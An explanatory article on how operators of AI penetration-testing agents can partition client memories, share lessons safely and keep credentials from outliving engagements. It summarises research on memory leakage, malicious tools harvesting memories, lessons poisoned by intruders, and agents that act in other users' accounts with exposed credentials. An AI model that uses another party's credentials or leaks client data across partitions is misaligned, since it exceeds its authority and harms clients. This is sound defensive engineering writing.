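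Some designs label each derived memory by its origin, so that harmless ones can leave the partition. The obvious method gives every memory from a session the strictest label of anything the agent read in it. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, points out that this would make most memories unusable. In its design, the system divides a conversation into segments of known origin, extracts possible memories, and identifies the segments that support each one. It then looks for the least restrictive label under which each memory is still well supported.

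For example, a public manual might state that a brand of maintenance software keeps passwords in its configuration files. The agent could then store that fact as public, even if it had also seen such a file at the hospital. If the hospital's file were the only evidence for it, the memory would stay private. The method depends on correctly tracing the evidence for each memory, since a mistake could label one of the hospital's secrets as public. *AgentKernel* adds some protection by keeping memories private by default and never sharing highly sensitive ones automatically.

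Summaries can also help inside a partition. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that storing summaries instead of the original text substantially reduced how much an attacker could extract, with only a small loss of personalisation. Summarising may hurt a security agent's performance more, because its work often depends on an exact address or command.

Data can also leak through shared tools. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Isolated but Exposed* that a malicious tool could collect a user's private memories even though the system isolated them from other users. An agent that sends the hospital's details to an outside vulnerability-lookup service also moves them beyond the partition, so the operator has to control what the agent may send as well as what it may read.

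Ordinary software faults can mix users' data too. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), an engineering blog post, describes a 2023 ChatGPT incident. When someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, part of the reply stayed in a reusable connection to a cache, and the next user of that connection received it. Names, billing addresses and partial card numbers leaked this way for nine hours, although the application's code was correct. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in systems that connect models to tools, recommends that every component, including the cache, check a token identifying the customer before it returns data. Giving each engagement its own cache would be safer still.

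Administrators can often reach every partition. *memorywire* (2026), which describes a common format for agents' memory operations, acknowledges this problem in the screen where staff approve, reject or merge memories. The software stops someone working on one agent's memories from changing another's by guessing a record number. But everyone uses the same access token, so the screen doesn't distinguish between members of staff. A security firm with this arrangement couldn't limit Hospital A's notes to the people who worked on the hospital's test. It would need a separate login for each person, with access only to named clients.

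### When the client is the wrong boundary

Suppose a healthcare group owns Hospital A and several clinics and signs one contract for all of them. If the operator treats the group as one client, an agent testing a clinic can read notes about the hospital's network. The group may accept this while it owns the clinic. If it sells the clinic and the new owner hires the same operator, the new owner might reasonably get the clinic's notes, but the shared store also contains the hospital's. Giving the hospital and each clinic its own namespace would avoid having to separate the records later.

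Software sometimes enforces boundaries within a customer less carefully than boundaries between customers. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that divided each customer's agents into groups called fleets. When an agent requested a memory by its record number, the service checked the record's customer but not its fleet, so an agent without permission to read across fleets could fetch another fleet's record. Searches had a fleet filter, but about 44% of test searches from the wrong fleet found the record. After a repair at the end of May 2026, a repeat test of the unauthorised agent found no leaks in 36 attempts. An operator that relies on divisions within a client should test them as thoroughly as those between clients.

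The maintenance contractor is a supplier to both Hospital A and Company B, so the operator has notes about it in both partitions. If the contractor later hires the operator itself, the agent shouldn't read either set, because the hospital and Company B paid for that information and may not want the contractor to have it. Partitioning also has a disadvantage for Company B. The operator's staff may know from the hospital job that the contractor's password is exposed, but the agent working for Company B can't use or mention that information. The operator would have to ask the hospital for permission to warn the contractor, as a human tester would.

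Sometimes even two jobs for the same client need separate memories. An agent checking Hospital A's repairs should have last year's findings, but those findings would spoil a test of how far an outsider could get. Two government assignments against the same network could also need separate memories if they have separate legal authority and separate teams, who may not know about each other's work.

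One workable rule is to give each engagement its own namespace, which later engagements can read only with the client's approval. AWS's guidance supports this, since it treats access across partitions as an exception that someone has to grant. HackerOne's rule has a similar effect, since an agent can use an old report only if the customer supplies it. The approval should cover the network map and past findings but not passwords, because an agent may act on an old credential without considering whose it is. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examines this risk in shared memory.

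Approving information by type alone may be too crude. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), which gives agents memories with several levels of sharing, bases its privacy labels on individuals' survey answers, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user and open for another. To test for leaks, the researchers planted private facts in files with ordinary names, such as a half-finished loan application called form.txt. They checked whether the agent opened each file and whether the fact then reached the log used for writing memories, the user's own store, or another user's store. An operator could run the same test between two engagements for one client, using invented server names instead of the loan application.

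For government taskings, the list of approvals may also be sensitive. An entry that lets one tasking read another's notes reveals that the other tasking exists, so the operator would have to restrict access to the list as well as to the memories.

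## The case for carrying lessons between clients, and what an agent loses without them

A separate memory for each client helps an agent when it returns to Hospital A, but not when it tests a client for the first time. Company B's memory starts empty, even if the operator has tested forty companies with similar systems. Some developers therefore want the agent to use general lessons from earlier jobs, as a human tester would.

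The argument for carrying lessons between clients starts from how people learn the trade. Someone who has tested ten hospitals knows which products tend to be badly configured and which lines of attack usually waste a day. Firms charge for that experience. Clients expect a consultant to keep their names, passwords and networks confidential, but not to forget what the work taught them when the contract ends. A general lesson need not contain any of those details. Each client also benefits, because lessons from earlier tests improve its own. An agent that starts from nothing repeats the same mistakes for every client, and each client gets a worse test as a result.

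The comparison with human testers is imperfect because they soon forget exact addresses and file names and can usually tell what would be indiscreet to repeat, whereas an agent's memory holds the exact text until someone deletes it. The case for sharing therefore depends on whether software can extract a lesson without the client's details, and on how much such lessons improve the agent's work.

### How Co-RedTeam turns finished work into lessons

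*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built mainly by Google researchers, that learns from its own attacks. It searches a program's source code for vulnerabilities and tries to confirm each one by exploiting it in an isolated container. Several agents divide up the planning, running and evaluating of the attack, and share a long-term memory that carries over between tasks.

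The memory has three layers. The first contains vulnerability patterns, each recording how a flaw first showed up in the code, what the agent suspected, which test confirmed the flaw, and which false leads delayed that confirmation. The second contains strategies, such as studying a target's configuration before preparing an attack, and warnings from failed plans. The third contains technical actions, which are commands and scripts that worked, and corrections for those that didn't. He and colleagues keep the layers apart because recognising a flaw in code, planning an attack and writing a working command require different amounts of detail.

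A language model writes each memory entry from the attack plan, the execution logs and the evaluating agent's comments. The system's own verdict on the attempt determines whether the entry records a practice to repeat or a mistake to avoid. On a later task, an agent searches the memory with a few technical keywords, such as a programming framework and a type of flaw, and the system returns the three entries with the closest embeddings.

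The three published sample entries all concern single sign-on, which lets a user reach several applications with one login. The strategy entry is an instruction to work out which login protocol the target uses before choosing a test. The other two cover a weakness in one of those protocols. None mentions a particular target, so at least some useful lessons can be written without identifying a client's systems.

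Technical actions are the riskiest layer to share because a saved command may still contain an address, an account name or a file path, whereas a strategy is several steps removed from the log it came from. One of the paper's examples of a technical lesson is a wrong guess about a file path and its correction. He et al. worked with public benchmarks, where nothing is confidential, and they describe no step for removing such details, so an operator with real clients would have to add one.

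### What the lessons are worth

He and colleagues measured the value of the memory by switching it off on three benchmarks. CyBench consists of hacking-competition puzzles, BountyBench uses flaws in real software, and in CyberGym the agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities. The complete system's scores match those it got with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025.

| Benchmark and task | Success with memory | Success without memory |
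|---|---|---|
| CyBench | 59.1% | 50.0% |
| BountyBench, exploiting a described flaw | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| BountyBench, finding a flaw | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| CyberGym | 31.5% | 22.6% |

Without the lessons, the agent lost a third of its successful exploits on BountyBench. That is a large effect, but the ability to run commands and see the results mattered far more: without that ability, success on CyBench fell to 17.5%. Some of the differences rest on very few tasks. All the BountyBench scores are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 tasks, so the drop in finding flaws would be from five successes to three.

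These figures probably overstate what an agent loses when its operator wipes it between clients. He and colleagues had preloaded the memory with a small set of entries from security databases and human experts, and switching off the memory appears to have removed those too. An operator that destroys everything after each job could still include entries like these in the image it uses to start every machine, because they contain nothing from any client.

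A second experiment is closer to the choice the operator faces. He and colleagues ran CyberGym's tasks in sequence with Gemini 2.5 Pro and tracked the average success rate over 100 tasks at a time. They compared four agents: one with no memory, one that had the handbook but couldn't add to it, one that began with an empty memory and added lessons as it went, and one that had the handbook and also added lessons.

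The handbook helped from the start, but the agents that couldn't learn soon stopped improving. Both learning agents kept getting better, and the one that began empty gradually closed the gap with those that had started with the handbook. The agent that had the handbook and could also learn did best. An agent that an operator wipes after each job is like the one with a fixed handbook, so wiping loses the difference in performance between that agent and the one that also learned. The paper shows this difference in a graph but doesn't give a figure for it.

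Even if they had, it would be hard to apply to a firm's clients. In every CyberGym task, the agent receives some code and a description of the flaw to reproduce, whereas clients' networks differ in many ways. The memory may also have stored facts about particular programs that helped when a similar program came up again. He and colleagues don't separate the value of such facts from that of general technique. An operator may have no right to carry facts about a target to another job, so part of the measured gain might not be available to it. They also switched off all three layers together, so it is unclear how much an operator would lose by sharing strategies and discarding the commands.

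### Memory within a single job

Much of the research on memory in security agents is about what an agent remembers during one test. Some of the results are impressive, but they aren't evidence against wiping the agent after each engagement, because the agent keeps its notes until then.

*APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated tester that keeps a short log for each stage of an attack. Each entry records the attempt number, the command and whether it succeeded, but not the command's output. The tester adds the current stage's log to the next prompt so the model can avoid commands that have already failed. Using GPT-4o, the tester attacked seven services on Metasploitable 2, a practice machine with deliberate flaws, ten times each. It succeeded in 59 of 70 runs with the log and 46 without it.

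Li and colleagues also compared the log with other ways of remembering, in five runs each. With the log, all five runs succeeded and about 17% of commands were duplicates. With the full conversation, two runs succeeded and 40% of commands were duplicates. With periodic summaries, one run succeeded and 69% of commands were duplicates, which the researchers attribute to summaries leaving out essential details. During a job, then, the agent seems to need a precise record of what it has done. That record is full of the client's details and has little value to anyone else.

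CHAP, a system from two Swedish research institutions, replaces the agent partway through a penetration test. In *Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents*, Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues compare this to people working in shifts. When the history passes 30,000 tokens, or when the agent decides it has reached a natural break, another agent writes a handoff note. The note covers a map of the network, the current position in it, open sessions, the attacks tried so far and the areas already explored. A fresh agent then continues from that note without the full history.

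Vangeli and colleagues ran 11 challenges twice with GPT-5.1 Codex mini. The ordinary agent, which kept its whole history, solved three challenges in each run, and the agent with handoff notes solved four. Across both runs, each agent solved five different challenges. The notes cut the average cost by 32%, mostly on failed attempts. Successful attempts took about 20 more steps with the notes, which the researchers attributed to information lost at each handoff. With so few challenges, the gain in success could be luck. But the experiment suggests that an agent can continue a job from compact notes without doing noticeably worse, which is useful to an operator whose machines shut down every few hours.

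Operators might also want to delete material before a job ends, for instance to limit how long a harvested password stays in the prompt. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, measured how mid-task deletion affects agents that fix software bugs. They ran two agents on 100 tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 9,400 runs in total. They varied what they deleted (the model's reasoning, the output of its tools or both), how much, and how soon.

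The timing of deletion made a large difference. The agents solved significantly fewer tasks in 5 of 42 comparisons when the researchers waited two turns before deleting anything, and in 19 of 42 when they deleted material before the model had read it. Deleting old reasoning did little harm. Deleting both reasoning and tool output from every turn older than two reduced the number of tasks one agent solved from about 73 to 59, and the number the other solved from about 75 to 43.

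The agents often fetched missing output again, at up to 7.5 times the normal rate when deletion was delayed. A software agent can reread a file at little risk, but a security agent may have to rescan the hospital's servers, which adds traffic to a working network and may fail if the agent has since lost access.

Deletion didn't reliably save money either. Many model providers charge less for the part of a prompt that repeats the previous one, and deleting an old passage means paying full price for everything after it. Under that kind of pricing, delayed deletion was not cheaper than keeping everything in any of the 42 comparisons.

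When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted scattered words instead of whole passages, one agent sometimes mistook the fragments for software damage and tried to repair it. An operator that masks a password during a job should therefore leave a clear notice in its place. It is safer to let the agent keep all but the most dangerous secrets in its working notes until the engagement ends, and to destroy the notes then.

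### Whether stronger models need less memory

If better models could work without stored lessons, agents would lose less from wiping as models improved. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* They ran five testing systems on 104 web challenges. Success rates ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with the newer GPT-5, so the choice of system made less difference. Deng and colleagues conclude that many features of these systems, such as summaries and libraries of tool documentation, compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

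They expect agents to keep having trouble tracking long attacks, even as models improve. In 200 failed runs, they attributed 18% of the failures to forgetting, as when an agent found credentials early on and had lost them by the time it needed them. Lessons from other clients wouldn't solve this problem, because it arises within a single job. The library of documentation is closer to what an operator would carry between clients, and they expect that kind of help to lose value.

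Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, gave two versions of PentestGPT extra memory in the form of a record of the parts of the target each had already explored. The older version used the openly available model Kimi K2.5, with a person typing in its commands, and the newer one ran by itself on Claude Opus 4.8. The newer version solved all three practice machines with or without the record. The researchers tested the older one with the record on only one machine, which it could already solve, and the record nearly tripled the model's reasoning time at each step.

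The experiment doesn't show that strong models no longer need memory, because the newer version kept its ordinary database of tasks and observations in every run. The extra record was meant to stop the agent from exploring the same ground twice, but the agent never did that on these short targets. The two versions also differed in model, software and degree of autonomy, so Lovelace and colleagues can't attribute the difference in performance to any one of these.

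Their review of failures suggests that planning is the greater weakness. In three failed runs of the older version, the agent had findings that could have led to a solution but kept varying an attack that wasn't working. In one, it also repeated earlier analysis as if it had forgotten it. The researchers then tried the newer software with Claude Opus 5 on a longer target. In all three runs, the agent used up its allowance of decisions without gaining control of the machine. It never repeated a task it had lost sight of, but it kept dividing the same areas into smaller tests. A stored strategy for deciding when to stop exploring and commit to an attack might help, but these runs began without lessons from earlier jobs, so they didn't test this.

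### Learning from other users

The closest test of sharing between clients comes from outside security. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system for agents that serve different people. Each person's agent keeps its own preferences and its own record of useful procedures, and ShareMem copies only the procedures into a common pool. The model that edits the pool has instructions to replace specific values with placeholders. For example, a shared coding procedure might include a step to check how the user likes to name things, without including the naming style of the person it came from.

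On a benchmark of web tasks, sharing increased the rate of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points over agents that used only their own user's memory, depending on the model. In one set of tests, sharing added 4.1 points when the user had no experience of the website, 1.3 points when the user's memory covered about half of what was needed, and nothing when it covered nearly all of it. If security work is similar, shared lessons would help most on a first test of an unfamiliar system. Hospital A's second test would gain little, because the hospital's own store would already contain the relevant experience.

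Hu and colleagues also tried sharing the preferences. They labelled each one with its owner, told the agent not to apply other people's, and reserved seven of the ten places in each search result for the current user. Among the failed tasks, they still found agents acting on other users' preferences. On a benchmark of delivery, shopping and travel services, this version had a lower average success rate than ShareMem with all four models. On coding tasks, two of the models did worse with it than with the current user's preferences alone.

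Labels and instructions would therefore be weak protection against an agent applying one client's convention, such as Hospital A's request to ignore a certain warning, to other clients. The operator has to keep such conventions out of the shared pool.

Bad lessons can also spread through a pool. When Hu and colleagues built the memories from agents' own attempts instead of correct human demonstrations, ShareMem's score fell by 5.9 points, compared with 1.5 points for agents that didn't share. The two groups were retrieving different kinds of examples, so the comparison isn't exact. But a security firm's lessons would also come from its agents' attempts, some of which will have succeeded by luck or failed for reasons the agent misunderstood. A lesson planted by an intruder could also reach every later client.

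The ShareMem experiments measure whether sharing helps or misleads an agent. They don't establish that the pool is safe to show to strangers. Hu and colleagues say anyone deploying such a system should obtain consent and add safeguards against unintended disclosure.

### One lesson at three levels of detail

At Hospital A, the agent learned that the maintenance contractor's password was in a configuration file. The operator could store that lesson in detail or in a more general form.

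| Stored lesson | What it still reveals | Use on other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's contractor connects through a certain product, and its password is in a configuration file on a named server | The client, its supplier, the product and the location of a working credential | Almost none, except on the contractor's other clients, where using it would be improper |
| At healthcare sites, this product may keep its remote-access password in a configuration file | That the operator has probably tested a healthcare client with this product | High wherever the product appears |
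| Check the configuration files of remote-access software for stored passwords | Almost nothing | Low, because it is standard advice |

The first version has to stay in the hospital's own store, and even there the password should be removed. The third is safe to share but hardly worth storing, because Co-RedTeam's standing instructions already tell the agent to look for secrets in configuration files.

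Most of the value is in the second version, which is also the hardest to judge. It contains no names, and most readers would learn nothing about the hospital from it. But Company B uses the same contractor, so it knows which product the contractor installs, and it may know that the contractor also works for Hospital A. If the agent's report mentioned a pattern "at healthcare sites", Company B could make a good guess at where the operator had seen it.

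Removing the words "at healthcare sites" does a lot to hide the hospital's identity and loses almost no useful information, since the product behaves the same way in a factory. The general rule would be to keep details of the product and drop details of the place. That works when the flaw is in a widely used product, but not when the product is rare or the hospital's own staff caused the flaw by setting the product up unusually, because then the technical detail itself points to the hospital.

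### Checking lessons before sharing them

The simplest check is for a person to read each lesson before it leaves the client's store. This is practical only if there are few lessons, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that there can be. In their coding tasks, the system tidied each user's lessons and then merged them into the pool, revising or removing old entries. The pools for three groups of 20 users ended up with 40, 17 and 1 entries, and a reviewer could read even 40 carefully in an afternoon. When the system only added entries, the pools grew to between 462 and 493 and the agents scored lower.

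The reviewer would catch a hospital's name or an address left in a script, and might also notice a lesson that is simply wrong. It is harder to judge whether a lesson that names no client still points to one, because the reviewer must know how common the product is and what other clients could work out. A reviewer who knows this has seen material from many clients, and firms try to limit that exposure. Firms can reduce the problem by having the people who worked on the hospital's test write the lesson themselves, in general terms, instead of editing what the agent wrote.

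An operator could also share a lesson only after tests for at least *k* clients have independently produced it, where the operator chooses *k*. With *k* = 3, someone who reads the lesson can't tell which of at least three clients it came from.

The operator should count the hospital and the clinics owned by the same group as one client. It should leave out the client about to receive the lesson, because if Company B is one of the three sources, it can rule itself out and is left with two. The rule also doesn't help if all three sources are hospitals and the lesson reveals something about hospitals in general that they would rather keep private.

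A minimum count also discards many of the most useful lessons. Suppose that 5% of clients use a product, the operator tests 40 clients a year, and every test of the product yields the same lesson. The chance that at least three clients produce the lesson within the year is about 32%. Lessons about common products meet the minimum easily, but the model probably already has that information. The operator also has to store the hospital's lesson until enough other clients produce it, and some program has to compare lessons across clients' stores. That program would need access to every store, which weakens the separation between clients.

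The remaining option is to learn from practice targets instead of client data. Co-RedTeam shows that this can work, since every lesson it learned came from public benchmarks, although its results are usually used to argue for letting agents accumulate experience in general. An operator could have its agent build up lessons on practice machines between jobs and load a fixed copy of them at the start of each engagement. The operator could then wipe the agent after every client without losing those lessons.

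Practice has its limits. Deng and colleagues point out that competition challenges have a planned solution, whereas a real system may have no exploitable flaw or may require a wide search to find one. An agent trained on such challenges could learn to expect a flaw where there is none. The most realistic target in their study imitates a company network with five machines, far fewer than a hospital has. Practice machines are also unlikely to include the specialised products that hospitals and factories use.

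An operator can fill some of those gaps by installing the products itself. After the hospital job, it could install a clean copy of the maintenance software in a laboratory and let the agent find the stored password there. The resulting lesson would contain nothing from the hospital's files. The hospital's test would still have prompted the choice of product, so the operator should test many products on a regular schedule, not only those it has just encountered at a client. It should also ask the hospital before using what it learned there to choose which products to test.

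For most operators, lessons from practice and public sources seem the best starting point. They would probably replace much of what a wiped agent loses, though no experiment has yet compared them with lessons from real clients. Operators could then add a few client lessons, limited to facts about products and each approved by a human reviewer and the client. These lessons should stay in readable text, because a reviewer can't inspect a lesson trained into the model's weights. The operator should also record which jobs each lesson came from, in case Hospital A later asks for everything derived from its test to be erased.

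## Keeping credentials from outliving the job

An operator that checks every lesson and separates every client's memory may still overlook a log containing the hospital contractor's password. This matters less if the password no longer works. Cancelling a password makes every copy useless, including those the operator never found and so could not delete.

Issued credentials are those someone gives the agent for the job, such as the key to its model provider and a test account on the hospital's network. The operator can arrange for whoever issued them to revoke them when the job ends. The operator can't revoke a harvested credential, such as the contractor's password, so it has to limit the copies and rely on the hospital to change the password.

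### Issuing a credential for one engagement

The quickest way to give an agent access is to put a permanent key in its settings. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of its identity specialists, says people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Anyone who gets hold of a key can use it, because it doesn't prove who is presenting it.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. Each credential should cover only the resources, operations and period the job needs. The guidance is for organisations using agents in general, and it advises giving agents only low-risk, non-sensitive work. A security agent may have to break into a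 hospital's network, which is high-risk and sensitive, so its operator should treat the advice as a minimum.

A secrets vault can create such credentials on demand. To log in to the database that holds the hospital's notes, the agent on the hospital job first proves its identity to the vault. If it used a password for this, it would have a permanent secret that gave access to all the others. Under SPIFFE, one of the standards NIST suggests, a trusted program on the hosting platform instead checks properties of the agent's software, such as which image it is running, and issues it a short-lived identity document. The operator can include the engagement in the name on that document. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it.

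Following the operator's policy, the vault then checks whether the hospital engagement is still open and whether its scope covers the requested access. If both are true, the vault connects to the database with its own administrator account and creates a new username and password for this agent.

The new login comes with a lease. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* describes this as a record of how long the credential lasts and whether the user can renew it. When the lease ends, HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used product of this kind, can cancel the credential at its source. For example, it deletes access keys from AWS as soon as someone revokes the keys' lease. OpenBao, a similar product, does the same with accounts in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers.

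A vault can do this only on systems where it can create and delete accounts. Hospital A is unlikely to give an outside firm that power over its network. It would probably create a test account itself and send the operator a fixed password. The operator could keep that password in Vault's key-value store, but this store doesn't issue leases, so the password wouldn't expire. The hospital should therefore set an end date when it creates the account.

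### Renewing, replacing and revoking

A short lease protects less if the agent keeps renewing it. Suppose a login has a one-hour lease and the hospital test lasts five days. If the agent renews the lease every hour, the same password works for all five days, and so does any stolen copy. Requesting a new login every hour instead would limit a stolen copy to at most an hour of use.

Either way, the operator should set each lease to expire no later than the end of the engagement. If *L* is the normal lease length, *t* the current time and *T* the end of the engagement, the vault should grant min(*L*, *T* − *t*). An agent that requests a one-hour lease with 20 minutes left in the engagement would get 20 minutes.

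HashiCorp counts a lease renewal from the moment of the request. An agent that receives a one-hour lease at 10:00 and asks for another hour at 10:40 has access until 11:40, not 12:00. The system that issues the credential can grant less time or ignore the request. HashiCorp also lets the operator set a maximum that renewals can't exceed.

At the end of the job, the operator should be able to revoke every login the agent requested without having to remember each one. In Vault, each lease ID starts with the path the agent used to request the secret, so if the operator sets up a separate path for Hospital A, one command revokes every lease under it. Revoking the agent's Vault token also revokes every lease created with it.

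Destroying the agent's machine may not revoke its credentials. Spring Cloud's *Lease lifecycle management (renewal and revocation)*, which covers a toolkit for connecting Java programs to Vault, describes how a program revokes its renewable leases when it shuts down. If a developer has switched that feature off, valid credentials stay active after the program exits. A crash could have the same effect, because the program might never run its shutdown steps. The operator should therefore revoke credentials from outside the machine and rely on expiry only as a backup. It also has to do this before closing its connection to the systems concerned, because a vault can't delete an account in a database it can't reach.

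Standards for agents' credentials are still unsettled, although most of the underlying technology is old. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* cites a proposal called "AI Agent Authentication and Authorization", which it describes as an individual draft, not a standard of the IETF, which standardises internet protocols. NIST's guidance on managing tokens is also a draft. An operator can build everything described here with existing products but can't yet show a client a certificate that the result meets an agreed standard for agents.

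### Keeping the secret away from the model

A credential that expires on time can still be misused while it is valid, so the operator should also keep it out of the prompt.

One way to keep a password out of the prompt is to pass it directly to the tool that needs it. fnox's *HashiCorp Vault* describes how the command-line tool fnox fetches a leased database login and gives it to a program as environment variables, named values the program receives when it starts. The model can write a command containing the variable's name without seeing the value. But an agent that can run commands freely can usually print its environment variables, perhaps while investigating an error, and the password would then enter the prompt.

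A proxy, like the relay in Wu and colleagues' experiment, gives stronger protection. It is a program that runs outside the agent's machine and holds the credential. The agent sends a request without the credential, and the proxy adds it, forwards the request and returns the reply. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended in August 2026 that operators block agents' connections by default and allow the ones they need through lists of approved destinations or "service-aware" proxies. This was interim advice, pending formal guidance.

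| How the agent gets access | Who can read the secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Password in the prompt | The agent, the model provider and anyone with the logs | Every later copy of the prompt contains it |
| Environment variable | The tool, and the agent if it looks | One command can print it into the prompt |
| Proxy | The proxy and the destination | The agent can still use the access, and some tools don't work through a proxy |

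The proxy has to tie each password to a destination. If it added the hospital's password to any request, an attacker could collect the password by persuading the agent to contact a server the attacker controls. Even an approved server can leak a secret if it has a diagnostic page that repeats whatever it receives, so the proxy should remove known secrets from replies before passing them to the agent.

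Web services are the easy case, but penetration testers also use tools for remote logins, file sharing and databases, and each protocol handles passwords differently. An operator could use a proxy for the model provider and its own web services, and short-lived environment variables for tools that can't use the proxy.

NIST also suggests binding tokens to a cryptographic key through a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. Anyone presenting the token must prove each time that they hold the key, so a token copied from a log is useless by itself. This helps less if the key is in a file next to the token, because the agent could copy both.

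### What a short lease doesn't stop

Many systems check a password only when someone logs in. If the agent logs in one minute before the lease ends, its session may stay open for hours, and a cookie from a web application may work for a week. The UK's cyber security centre advises organisations to treat authenticated sessions, SSH keys for remote logins and OAuth grants (permissions to use an account without its password) as things a misbehaving agent could exploit.

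ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a related weakness in software that checks an agent's permissions only at start-up and relies on that result afterwards. In their example, a customer-support agent gets broad access when it starts. An attacker who later takes over one of its components can use functions that should have required a new check for each request. They recommend that a central policy service check identity and permission on every request. For the hospital job, closing the engagement in the operator's records would then stop the agent's next request, even if its session was still open.

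The agent may also have created new ways in. Testers often add an account, install a key or schedule a program to show that an intruder could keep access after the first password was changed. These can keep working after the lease that the agent used to create them expires. The agent should therefore record each one as it adds it, so that the operator can remove them all before losing access. The hospital should then check for itself, because the agent may have failed to record something.

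Revoking a credential doesn't delete data the agent has already copied. If the agent copied a file of staff passwords while its login was valid, the operator would still have that file after the login expired.

### A password the operator cannot cancel

The operator could store the contractor's harvested password in Vault and later delete the entry, but the hospital's server would still accept the password. The operator can, however, control how many copies exist and where the agent uses them.

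It is best to replace the password before the model reads it, which the operator can do with a filter between the agent's tools and the model. When the agent opens the configuration file, the filter recognises a password field, sends the value to a sealed store and replaces it with a reference, such as "credential 17, contractor's remote login, found on Hospital A's maintenance server". The prompt, the notes, the logs and any summary written from them then contain the reference instead of the password. A filter that ran only when the agent saved a note would leave the password in the prompt history and with the model provider.

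Replacing a password with a reference disrupts the agent's work less than deleting the password would, because the agent still has a record of the login and where it applies. The agent can have a proxy use the password without reading it.

The agent loses some useful information. A tester who sees that a password consists of the hospital's name and a year might guess the passwords of other accounts. The operator could recover some of this information by letting the agent run narrow queries on the sealed store, such as whether two references have the same value. The filter will also miss some passwords, especially those that are ordinary words in the middle of a document, so the agent's notes still need to stay in the hospital's own store. The operator should destroy the notes unless it has the hospital's permission to keep them.

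The sealed store should use a key that belongs to this engagement, and the agent should have no permission to read from it. The report can identify the account and the file without printing the password. If the hospital needs proof of which password the agent found, the operator can give it a keyed fingerprint, a short code calculated from the password and a secret key. The hospital can then use the key to run the same calculation on its own copy of the password and compare the results. A fingerprint without a key would be risky because an attacker could calculate fingerprints for millions of likely passwords and look for a match. How long the operator should keep the sealed value depends on what evidence the client may need later.

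The operator should tell the hospital about a working remote-access password immediately, not in a report two weeks later, because a real intruder could find the same configuration file. The hospital then has to change, or rotate, the password and close any sessions opened with the old one. It also has to fix the configuration file, or the new password will end up there too.

Rotation can take time because the contractor's staff may use the login to maintain medical equipment, and the hospital has to warn them before changing it. The contractor may also have used the same password at other customers' sites, where the hospital can't change it. Until the hospital confirms the change, the operator should assume that every copy it holds still works. Once the hospital has confirmed it, the operator has little reason to keep the password.

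### Checking every use

During the hospital test, the agent may have good reason to log in with the contractor's password to find out how far an intruder could get. NIST warns that even agents with strictly limited permissions may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access. Most organisations would consider this behaviour a fault, but it is part of the job in a penetration test, so banning the use of found passwords would defeat the purpose of the test.

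The operator can instead have the proxy check each use of a credential. The proxy allows the agent to use a credential on a system only if the agent found the credential during the same engagement, the system is in that engagement's scope, and the engagement has not ended. The client should also have agreed to the use of passwords found during the test.

With this rule, the agent can use credential 17 on the hospital's remote-access server. The proxy blocks the credential on the contractor's own website, which is outside the scope of the hospital's test. It also blocks it at Company B, because the reference belongs to a different engagement.

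Under this rule, whether the agent may use a password depends on where the agent got it. If the contractor used one password for all its customers, the agent might find the same one in Company B's files. It would then be allowed to use that password on Company B's systems, because the agent found it during Company B's test. A blocklist of old clients' passwords would prevent this legitimate use. It would also show the operator that the two clients shared a password, which neither had agreed to reveal.

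The check fails if the agent has read the password and can connect to a system without going through the proxy. The operator therefore has to hide the password and block other routes out of the machine. NIST warns that people who get too many approval requests start to approve them without thinking. Asking a person only when the agent first tries to use a found password on a new system would therefore be more practical than asking about every use.

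### Whether agents use other people's passwords

Suppose these measures fail and the contractor's password is still in memory when the agent starts work at Company B. *Whose Credential Is It?* provides the most detailed evidence on what the agent would do with it. The researchers used AppWorld, a simulated world of consumer apps in which 99 invented users have accounts on services modelled on Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. Each agent did errands for one user, and its memory could contain other users' logins. Nobody attacked the agents, and the danger was that an agent would become a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that uses one person's authority on behalf of someone else.

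The researchers separated three events that other tests tend to run together. Exposure means that another user's credential reaches the prompt. Behaviour means that the agent acts in that user's account. Harm means that something in the account changes. In AppWorld, no agent acted in another user's account without having that user's credential in its prompt, and nothing else could change the account records that the researchers checked. The probability of harm is therefore a product:

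Pr(harm) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(behaviour | exposure) × Pr(harm | behaviour)

A test that measures only exposure effectively assumes that the agent always acts on what it sees.

The researchers put all 763 logins from the users' histories into one shared store and retrieved notes from it for 414 tasks. In their main set-up, the five notes returned for a task included another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps the task required. Across 54 set-ups, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only dividing the store by user eliminated this exposure.

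Yet the agents rarely used what they found. An agent using a DeepSeek model, given ordinary notes about earlier sessions, did not act in another user's account in any of 60 tasks. It did so in three tasks when the researchers reworded the notes as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 tasks.

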